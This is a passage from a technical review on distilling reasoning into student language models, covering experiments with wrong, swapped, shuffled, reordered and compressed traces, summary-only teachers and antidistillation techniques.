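Across all runs, including a second set with a different training loss, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. The Llama student lost the most, about a fifth of its gain. The pattern also held for long traces averaging 9,000 tokens, where the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5 with right answers and 44.4 with wrong ones.

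The students did not simply memorise the wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues tested them on the training problems, the 4-billion-parameter student that had seen only wrong answers to these problems solved 34.6% of them, up from 13.1% before training. The student that had seen only right answers solved 36.4%. One likely reason the wrong answers were not memorised is that a teacher's wrong attempts at a problem often end on different answers, so no single wrong answer is repeated most of the time.

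These results complicate the rule that the harmful errors are those that spread. In one trace from Yu and colleagues, the teacher multiplies a long series of fractions in which most terms cancel. It starts the series one term too late, cancels correctly and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The error propagates, since every later line uses the wrong starting point, but the method is right and a student could learn it from this trace. Havrilla and Iyer's propagated errors could affect any number in any trace, while a competent teacher may slip only once. How much of the trace remains usable seems to matter more than whether the error reaches the answer. Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local flaws in otherwise sound reasoning, and have not tested traces whose reasoning breaks down completely.

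The comparison may also slightly understate the harm of training on wrong answers. Models fail more often on hard problems, so the wrong traces include a larger share of them, and hard questions made better training data in the OpenThoughts experiments.

Adding wrong traces helps when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 512 correct traces, and it scored 20.4%. When they added 2,560 wrong traces, it scored 26.4%. The benefit was smaller when they started with more correct traces.

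In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Tian, Ma and colleagues report that traces with wrong answers can be better training data than traces with right ones. They trained students of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B. Neither kind of trace was consistently better on mathematics tests, but on general reasoning tests every student scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 66.2 instead of 51.4. Tian and colleagues think that wrong traces are more varied and so keep the student from overfitting, which is a risk when it trains on the same few thousand traces 20 times.

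Most of those traces may have contained no mathematical mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong ones by type of error and put 2,599 (71%) under "Evaluation System", a label that suggests a problem with the marking. It put only 27 under "Calculation". Part of the 10 to 15 points may also come from how the students formatted their answers. Before training, the Llama student scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score far higher, so the software evidently couldn't read its answers.

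Tian and colleagues' second dataset, made up of general-knowledge questions, is a better test of bad reasoning because Gemini classified 47% of its wrong traces as faulty logic and attributed only 23% to the evaluation system. Training on wrong answers lowered the four Qwen students' scores on general reasoning by 2.3 to 5.0 points. Their mathematics scores changed by between a gain of 3.6 points and a loss of 1.0. Real errors therefore seem to lower scores modestly on the kind of question where they occur, with some benefit elsewhere.

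Structure may not fully explain any of these results. Chandra and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues cite, stress the distribution of the training text instead. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues scrambled the tokens in a tenth of the sentences without lowering a tiny student model's accuracy.

Tolerating errors is also different from learning to correct them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tried to teach correction directly by adding one to four errors to 20% of the training traces, choosing the kinds of mistake that its models tended to make. Each error was followed by a step that recognised it and a step that corrected it. The researchers trained the students to write only the recognition and the correction, so that they would not learn to make the mistake. The students did not learn to correct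 themselves, and giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in the loss didn't significantly help.

### Noisy examples in a prompt

Models are much less tolerant of errors in a prompt. Havrilla and Iyer showed GPT-4 six worked additions and asked it to solve a new one in the same way. It scored 92% with clean examples, but its accuracy fell steadily to zero as they flipped digits in a larger share of the examples. When the task was to find the median of five numbers, accuracy fell from 37% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Deleting lines from the examples did less harm, probably because GPT-4 can add without written steps.

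*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested this more widely with a dataset called NoRa. Irrelevant thoughts in the examples lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%, and inaccurate ones lowered it by 2.2% to 40.4%. Having the model correct itself or vote among several attempts helped little. Giving it a single clean rationale to compare with the noisy ones worked better, raising accuracy by 17.8% on average.

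A prompt contains only a few examples, so random errors cannot cancel out. How much these errors matter depends on what the model already knows. Havrilla and Iyer cite earlier work in which wrong rationales in ordinary language barely affected prompted models. They suggest that their own traces did more harm because they set out an unfamiliar procedure, which GPT-4 could learn only from the examples.

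A prompting test is therefore a poor way to decide whether a set of rationales is good enough for training. It does show that careful checking is most useful for the handful of worked examples that many projects use to prompt the teacher. A mistake in one of those can affect every rationale the teacher writes.

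## Training on reasoning that does not fit the problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University and its collaborators train students on correct answers paired with reasoning traces that are false or belong to another problem. For example, the solution of 35 × 8 might come before the answer to 47 × 6. Such traces can't teach a student to derive the answers, so any benefit must come from something else. The group takes its results as evidence that the meaning of a trace hardly matters for learning. But students may also be able to answer many of the test questions without a trace, in which case a bad one would do little harm.

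### Mazes with the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a route through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces generated by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of two numbers: the steps from the start and the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* has processed it. A program can replay the trace and find any step that breaks the algorithm's rules.

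The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values. Each trained on 500,000 mazes with correct routes. For some models, the examples included no trace. For others, each route came after either the correct trace or the trace of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model wrote a legal route to the goal.

| Mazes in training | Trace in training | Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
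|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On loop-free mazes, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones and far better than no trace. On random-wall mazes, swapped traces worked much better than correct ones, and repeat runs with other random seeds gave similar results. None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace. Reinforcement learning on another 10,000 mazes didn't change that, although it raised the score on loop-free mazes to 99.5%. It also raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%. However, the share of that model's correct routes that came with a valid trace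 fell from 81% to 43%.

Swapped traces probably work better than correct ones because a student trained on correct traces learns to read the route off its own search, so one slip in thousands of tokens can ruin the answer. A swapped trace contains no information about the route, so the student has to learn to find it from the maze itself, and mistakes in the trace do no harm. The error counts fit this explanation, though Valmeekam and colleagues did not test it. Among the students trained on random walls, 31% of responses from those given correct traces contained a malformed line, compared with 4% from those given swapped traces.

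In a smaller experiment with 50,000 loop-free mazes, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters, but with every trace swapped it matched or exceeded the result for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that student models need a consistent pattern more than a correct one. Havrilla and Iyer similarly found that deleting every line did less harm than deleting three-quarters of them. A faulty script that attaches some traces to the wrong problems produces a mixture, so the good scores for complete swapping are weak evidence that such a fault is harmless.

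### Questions that come with the facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested false reasoning as training data for pretrained student models. They used questions that come with the facts needed to answer them, and divided the reasoning into two steps that software can check. For example, a question from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time, asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University. The facts include his jobs at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The classification step gives the relation between the two periods ("during"), and the retrieval step quotes the fact about the museum. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers inserted a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

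They did the same for MARCO, a set of real search queries with web passages, and bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles. The scores are percentages of correct final answers:

| Test | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
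| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones in three of the seven rows, so correct reasoning does not guarantee a better student. But they did better with no trace than with correct traces in five of the seven rows. The only large gain from any trace is Qwen's on MARCO, where its score of 3.4% without one is so far below Llama's that it may reflect badly formatted answers. Traces can therefore improve results very little on these questions.

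The 11-point gap between correct and incorrect traces for Qwen on CoTemp QA is too large to be chance, since the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points. It may have the same cause as the gap on mazes. After training on correct traces, Qwen named the right relation for only 47% of questions and retrieved the right fact for 79%, and a student that relies on its trace will carry those mistakes into its answer. Students trained on incorrect traces seem to have ignored their traces when answering, because a statistical test found no significant link between whether the trace was right and whether the answer was.

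The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. Students trained on them still retrieved the right fact for 57% (Qwen) and 74% (Llama) of CoTemp questions, which is surprising because the training traces gave only wrong facts at that step. Either the scoring was lenient or many of the wrong facts were partly right. On bAbI, the figure was 0%, as expected.

### R1 traces, summaries and explanations

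For CoTemp QA, Bhambri and colleagues also collected traces from DeepSeek-R1, keeping those with correct answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write a summary of each trace in under 100 words and a separate explanation of the answer. They trained four students on each kind of text, two with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. R1's full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The correct two-step traces did worst, and *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the companion paper, ranks the incorrect ones lowest alongside them.

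The traces suggest a reason. One question asks who employed Stine Bosse at the same time as TDC. R1's trace goes through nine other employers, compares the dates of each job with her time at TDC, and finds two that overlap. The two-step trace only names the relation and quotes the two relevant facts. It is correct, but it leaves out the comparison of dates, which is most of the reasoning the question requires. A student that can pick the right facts without comparing dates could have answered without writing a trace. R1's traces are also much longer, so the experiment can't show whether the comparisons or the extra tokens helped.

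The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, in four groups of 25 that each saw one kind. Participants read five examples and scored them from 1 to 5. For how well the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, R1's traces scored 3.31, the explanations 4.29, the summaries 4.53 and the correct two-step traces 4.86. R1's traces were also the most tiring, at 4.65 for mental demand compared with 2.31 for the two-step traces. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages, since the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number.)

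Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write training traces and explanations for users separately. This advice is sensible, but the ratings are weak evidence of whether a trace's meaning matters to a student model. A long trace can be sound but unpleasant to read, and nobody asked the participants to check each step.

### Word problems that need more steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch and swapped traces between school-style word problems generated by iGSM, a program that let them control the problems' length. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, or 21. Each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, for a total of 39 organs. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16, and the number of organs in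 the marsh, 21 × 16, becomes 14. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so software can check every line of a model's trace.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
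| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The 82% for swapped traces is high largely because 57% of the problems in that column need five operations or fewer, and the student solved almost all of those. Its accuracy fell to 66% on problems with eight operations, 30% with eleven and 20% with fifteen. With more than fifteen, it did barely better than a model that always answers 0, which would score about 15% because a single zero makes every later product zero. The student trained without traces did at least as well at every length, with 85% at eight operations and 49% at eleven. Swapped traces therefore didn't help on these problems, and they lowered accuracy on the longer ones.

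The length of a chain of operations matters because these models have 12 layers and each token passes through every layer once, which limits how many dependent calculations a model can do between reading the question and writing the next token. A short chain fits within that limit, but in a longer one the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back to continue. A trace about another problem takes up the space where those results should go.

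Shuffling is much milder than swapping, although no trace from the shuffled-trace students passed the checker either. The researchers randomly reordered all the tokens in the sentences at the start of each trace and left the rest intact. At the 10% setting, those sentences contained about 21% of the trace's tokens. The shuffled part still had the right names and values, so later steps could use them, and the early steps are often simple enough to do without writing them out. The result shows that a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation. But accuracy dropped quickly as the shuffled part grew, which suggests that students still need the trace's content.

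Even a student trained on correct traces did not consistently write valid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Many of these 750 invalid traces were nearly right. In 352, the software couldn't parse some part of the text. In another 234, the model used the wrong quantity but still had the right number, which happens easily when every number lies between 0 and 22. In 119, it made a mistake and later multiplied by zero.

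The checker's verdict also predicted whether the student's answer was correct. At 23 operations, the student was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. On unfamiliar problems, however, a correct answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning.

### When a student needs the trace

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati's group argues that traces help for reasons unrelated to what they mean to a reader. The group speculates that a trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more probable. The strongest support comes from the loop-free mazes, where swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. The student trained on routes alone did badly, which suggests that these mazes were not easy to solve without a trace.

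Part of the answer may be the training method. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), a model with 8 million parameters solved 93.8% of 30 × 30 mazes after training without traces to predict several steps of the route. A model of the same size solved 18.8% with ordinary next-token training. The mazes may differ from those in *Beyond Semantics*, but a small model can evidently find such routes without writing out a search, even though ordinary training on the routes doesn't teach it to. A swapped trace is still a correct search of some other maze, so predicting it could teach a student which cells are neighbours and how walls block a path. Replacing the traces with random tokens of the same length would test this, but Valmeekam and colleagues report no such experiment.

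The extra tokens could also help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped on a task that splits into independent parts. Filler did not replace written steps when each step depended on the previous one. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), which studies reasoning traces at inference rather than in training, also concludes that content matters rather than length.

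The iGSM results, from the same group, are the clearest evidence that meaning matters once a problem is long enough. They are hard to explain if a trace only has to be consistent, since swapped traces are as uniform in style as correct ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes gave a different result because the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within the same grid, while harder iGSM problems need a longer chain of calculations. Valmeekam and colleagues tested mazes that need longer searches, but they report results only for a model trained on correct traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% within the training range to 16.2% on the longest searches. How a student trained on swapped traces would do on these mazes is unknown.

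The meaning of the reasoning therefore seems to matter little when the student can answer without intermediate steps, as it can for most of Bhambri and colleagues' questions, but a great deal when it needs those steps.

### From small models to pretrained students

Researchers who train a model from scratch know everything in its training data. If a student solves mazes after training only on mismatched traces, it can't have learned to search from earlier data. Such experiments can therefore prove that accurate answers don't require valid traces, but they don't measure how much false traces harm a pretrained student, which can already do some arithmetic and has learned from ordinary text that earlier sentences usually help to predict later ones. The iGSM students were also trained on about 51 million problems, while most distillation projects use thousands or hundreds of thousands.

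Valmeekam and colleagues checked one pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the searches written out in English:

| Training trace | Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones because training on swapped traces raised Qwen's score on loop-free mazes far above the 1.3% it had before fine-tuning. But training on the routes alone did too. Compared with routes alone, swapped traces brought no notable gain on any type of maze and lowered the score on caves by 23 points, while correct traces raised it by 21 points on mazes with long corridors. As the researchers note, Qwen may have seen mazes in its earlier training, which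 would explain why it needed so little help.

In mathematics, false reasoning looks more harmful. NovaSky's 32-billion-parameter student ended up about ten points below its starting level when every step in its training traces came from another problem. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In each corrupted example, they changed one step to imitate a mistake the model had actually made, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated everything after it. The student's average score fell from 43.6% with no corrupted examples to 13.8% when all were corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

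That average covers three kinds of corruption: a wrong trace with a wrong answer, a correct trace with a wrong answer, and a wrong trace with the correct answer. The last kind did the least damage, so the effect of false reasoning alone is smaller than 13.8%.

Misra and colleagues then gave every student reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and nearly all the damage disappeared. The students reached about 60%, and the worst was less than two points behind the one that had started from clean traces. Starting from eight examples that each contained a single nonsensical sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26, worked even better, reaching 69.3%. Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%. The nonsense examples can't have taught the model to add, so they probably taught it the layout of a solution, and the rewards then taught it to get the answers right. A project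 that stops after fine-tuning has no second stage to undo the damage from false traces.

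## Shortened, summarised and reordered rationales

Suppose a shortened solution of 47 × 6 leaves out the line "7 × 6 = 42" and goes straight to "240 + 42 = 282". A student model trained on the full solution can copy the 42 from the previous line, but one trained on the shortened solution has to identify 7 × 6 as the remaining step, calculate it and output the result, all in one pass through its layers. If it can't, training pushes it to get the number right by any other means, including memorising it.

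These gaps widen over a long solution. Suppose a student gets a product right 98% of the time when it writes out the multiplication, and 80% of the time when it has to give the result directly. The chance of getting all five products in a solution right then falls from 0.98⁵, or 90%, to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Havrilla and Iyer deleted lines at random, so the student models couldn't predict which ones would be missing. People and models that shorten a rationale on purpose tend to cut the same kinds of step, so their shortened rationales should be easier to learn from.

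### Answer and rationale as separate tasks

A student can also learn from a full rationale without ever having to write one. Hsieh and colleagues trained their T5 students on two tasks at once, using one prefix before the question to ask for the answer and another to ask for the rationale. For 47 × 6, the student would learn to write "282" after one prefix and the three lines of working after the other. The loss is

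> loss = answer loss + λ × rationale loss

where λ sets how much the rationale counts. Both tasks adjust the same parameters, so learning to write the working can improve the answers. In use, the student gets only the answer prefix and writes a few tokens.

These scores are from a student model with 220 million parameters. The first two datasets test whether a model can tell if one text implies another, and SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems.

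| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and answer as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training the student to produce answers and rationales as separate tasks worked best on all four datasets, but only the six-point gain on ANLI is large. The gain of about one point on CommonsenseQA could be noise. A student trained this way on an eighth of e-SNLI beat one trained on only the answers from the full dataset. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a teacher 27 times smaller than PaLM, still raised the ANLI score to 48.2, so the student didn't need the best teacher on that dataset.

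### Putting the rationale after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, got a similar effect by reordering the same text. They showed Mistral-7B-Instruct each question with its correct answer and had it write a short rationale. One question, from QuaRel, a set about physical comparisons, asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster. They then trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, with the rationale either before or after the answer.

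The table averages the three students' accuracy:

| Training text | CommonsenseQA (5 options) | OpenBookQA (4 options) | QuaRel (2 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
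| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Every student model did better on every dataset when the answer came before the rationale, by 3.3 points on average. In that order, shuffling the words of the rationale made almost no difference, but it severely hurt performance when the rationale came first.

When the answer comes first, the student learns to predict it from the question alone, and in use it can stop as soon as it has answered. The words after the answer affect the student's parameters only during training. When the rationale comes first, the student bases its answer on a rationale it has just generated. If it was trained on shuffled words, it can't predict which word should come next, so it generates a jumble that may repeat some words and omit the decisive ones, and it has to base its answer on that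 jumble.

Some of the collapse must have a simpler cause, which is that students often failed to give a readable answer at all. Some scored 33% on QuaRel, where guessing would score 50%. Wadhwa and colleagues saw the same failure when they replaced words in the rationales with a mask symbol. Students trained on heavily masked rationales placed before the answer wrote long runs of the symbol and often hit the length limit. Masking up to about 20% of the tokens did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. At 60%, students that wrote the rationale first did worse than those trained on answers alone, while students that answered first still did slightly better.

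The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's prediction, to pick the top 15 tokens from rationales that averaged 36. The baseball rationale became "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". These fragments worked at least as well as full rationales on average, even in random order. Words that crowdworkers picked as important helped less, averaging 73.4 on QuaRel. Words that merely resembled the answer didn't help, so the useful tokens seem to be those that connect the question to the answer. Meaningless filler tokens before the answer improved GPT-2 up to a point, but never as much as real rationales.

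The comparison between the two orders may be less informative than it looks. The full baseball rationale begins "The answer is B because", so a student that writes the rationale first still chooses B before giving any reason. If many rationales begin this way, which is likely when the teacher has seen the answer, both groups of students were answering before they gave reasons.

The results also may not carry over to long mathematics. A commonsense rationale mostly supplies a fact, such as that bodybuilders are stronger than nerds, which a student can learn in training and use later without writing it down. In calculating 47 × 6, the intermediate result 7 × 6 = 42 is useful only for that problem, and the student has to work out new intermediate results for the next one. A student that answers first has to produce 282 before writing any of the steps. On GSM8K, where problems take several steps,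 Magister and colleagues' largest student did far better when it wrote out its reasoning first than after training on answers alone. Wadhwa and colleagues tested only short question answering, and list this among their limitations.

### How much of a long trace a student can do without

Reasoning traces contain so much checking and repetition that a large cut need not remove many essential steps. Griot and colleagues had two models rewrite their Qwen teacher's traces, keeping the essential steps and the answer. Llama-3.3-70B shortened them to 14% of their original length on average, and Ministral-3-14B to 9%. These are the students' overall scores after training with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters:

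| Student | Full traces | Cut to 14% | Cut to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the best overall score for every student and both teachers. But training on a seventh of the text gave the smallest student 84% of the benefit of full traces, Llama 45% and the largest student 60%. The smallest student probably gains less from the teacher's detours because it can't imitate them well.

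The content that the rewriting keeps also matters. When the researchers instead cut off each original trace at the length of Ministral's version, the Llama student and the LoRA-trained 0.8-billion-parameter student did clearly worse. The two larger students did about as well with the cut-off traces as with the rewritten ones, but wrote longer responses.

Scores fell most in medicine, where the larger students lost 4.7 to 8.5 points after full fine-tuning. Medical traces are full of drug names and doses, so less can be cut safely. In mathematics, the milder cut raised the Llama student's score from 45.8% to 58.1%. After training on full traces, this student often hit the token limit before answering, so a higher limit might well remove the gain.

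Shortening the traces saves compute mainly after training, when the students are in use. It made training the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students three to five times as fast, but the teacher still has to write the full traces, which takes many more GPU-hours than the training, and rewriting them takes additional compute. The trained students' reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter, which saves compute on every question.

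### Skipping steps in short solutions

Short solutions have less to spare. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, trained students on 5,000 short rationales after deleting the steps that software ranked as least important. One of their rankings used how uncertain a language model was about the words in each step. With that ranking, the students' average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 were:

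| Student | All steps | 70% of steps | 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.1 | 42.5 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.1 | 58.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.3 | 74.8 | 73.3 |

(For the first two students, the paper's results tables appear to have the columns for deleted steps and deleted words the wrong way round. The table above corrects this, which brings the numbers into line with the paper's text and several of its other tables.)

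The strongest student lost only two points when half the steps were missing, while the others lost 17 and 21. It may have lost less because it could infer the missing steps. But all three could already solve many of these problems before training, so some of the damage may come from learning to skip steps they would otherwise have written.

Deleting individual words can be worse than deleting whole steps. When half the words were deleted under one ranking, the Llama student's score fell to 33.3%. It was 60.8% when Lyu and colleagues exempted numbers, operators and other mathematical symbols from deletion. A reader can follow a rationale without "so" or "the", but deleting the plus sign from "240 + 42 = 282" removes the operation.

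A rewriting model can avoid such damage by trimming the wording but keeping every step. When asked to halve the rationales in this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash still kept about 76% of the text, and the Llama student scored 68.1%, as good as with full rationales. When Gemini could also delete and merge steps, it kept about 78% of the text at a milder setting, but the student scored only 61.5%. Keeping every step therefore helped the Llama student even at similar length, though the same comparison for the 1.5-billion-parameter student shows a difference of only two points.

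Heavy rewriting sometimes raised scores on general knowledge and science questions, but the results were erratic. One of Llama's scores fell by 18 points between neighbouring settings.

Lyu and colleagues also shortened LIMO's long traces and tested the students on harder problems, including the 2024 AIME. The Llama student scored 27.1% with full traces and 25.9% to 27.2% with half the steps deleted, depending on how the steps were ranked. Deleting the steps made little difference, perhaps because the training changed the student too little for them to matter. LIMO has only 817 examples, so four passes in batches of 64 update the student's parameters only about 51 times.

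Too little training would also explain why students sometimes wrote more after training on shortened traces. Three of the four ways of rewriting LIMO's traces to half their length led to responses to mathematics problems that were 13% to 31% longer than after training on the full traces. Lyu and colleagues conclude that students trained on long traces remain wordy. But Griot and colleagues' students, trained on over 280,000 traces, did learn the shorter style. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on GSM8K solutions cut to 70% of their length also wrote less, averaging 134 tokens instead of 189.

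None of these experiments combined heavy compression, thorough training and competition-level problems. It is therefore unknown how far rationales for hard mathematics can be shortened without harming the student model, and a project would have to measure this on its own student.

### Teachers that return only a summary

Customers of the strongest closed models can get only shortened reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning, for safety reasons. Documentation from Vercel, a cloud company, shows that GPT-6 Astra also returns summaries. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models provide their full reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts itself will not do so for now.

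Anthropic has shown customers less of its models' reasoning over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default and a summary on request. Google's Gemini models also return summaries.

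A summary of the multiplication might read "Split 47 into 40 and 7, multiply each by 6, and add 240 and 42." It leaves out the working, but anyone who can multiply 7 by 6 can restore it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well summaries protect a teacher from distillation. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model either on an open teacher's full traces or on text that a small model had reconstructed from summaries of those traces. The student trained on reconstructed text did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two scored almost the same on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and Minerva. The researchers got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Gemini's summaries also helped, but the researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

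Javaheri and colleagues argue that a student only has to learn from the traces how to solve harder problems some of the time, because reinforcement learning then makes it more reliable. Without reinforcement learning, full traces still work better. Bhambri and colleagues also found that students trained without it mostly did better with R1's full traces than with summaries of them. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with students of at most 3 billion parameters. Their main comparison leaves out GSM8K, where students trained on reconstructed traces sometimes forgot more of what they had known.

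### Traces altered to teach less

A provider could instead show the whole trace but alter it so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this during generation by shifting the teacher's next-token probabilities toward text that is still likely under the teacher but makes poor training data. At equal teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than those trained on ordinary traces.

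The changes can be easy to see. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the altered traces often contain nonsensical tokens, broken grammar and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that they sometimes switch to another language partway through an English answer. Both papers aim for alterations that readers won't notice.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewords the teacher's finished reasoning traces while keeping them readable, and reports that students of up to 32 billion parameters perform worse when trained on the reworded traces. It also observes that students still assign low probabilities to the teacher's self-talk late in training, so these phrases influence the student far more than their content warrants.

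Reinforcement learning also weakens this kind of protection. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students fine-tuned on the resulting traces did worse, but after reinforcement learning, those trained at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces. Only the highest strength did lasting harm, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to be useful to customers. The student had half a billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, so the result may not hold for larger models, although any trace that explains a solution clearly to a customer also contains most of what a student needs to learn from it.

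## Why correct reasoning can suit a student badly

A rationale can be correct and complete and still be poor training data, because the student would almost never write that way. Take one step of 47 × 6 in two wordings:

> Multiply 7 by 6 to get 42.
>
> Six sevens, as one readily sees, make 42.

Both sentences are true and contain the same step, but most language models would assign the first a much higher probability. *Distribution fit* is how probable a text is under the student model before training.

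### Starting loss and perplexity

Researchers usually measure fit by the starting loss. They run the untrained student over the rationale and average −log *p* over its tokens. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Suppose the student gives the tokens of the first sentence a typical probability of 0.6 and those of the second 0.15:

> first wording: loss = −log 0.6 = 0.51, perplexity = 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7
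>
> second wording: loss = −log 0.15 = 1.90, perplexity = 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7

A perplexity of 6.7 means the student's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens.

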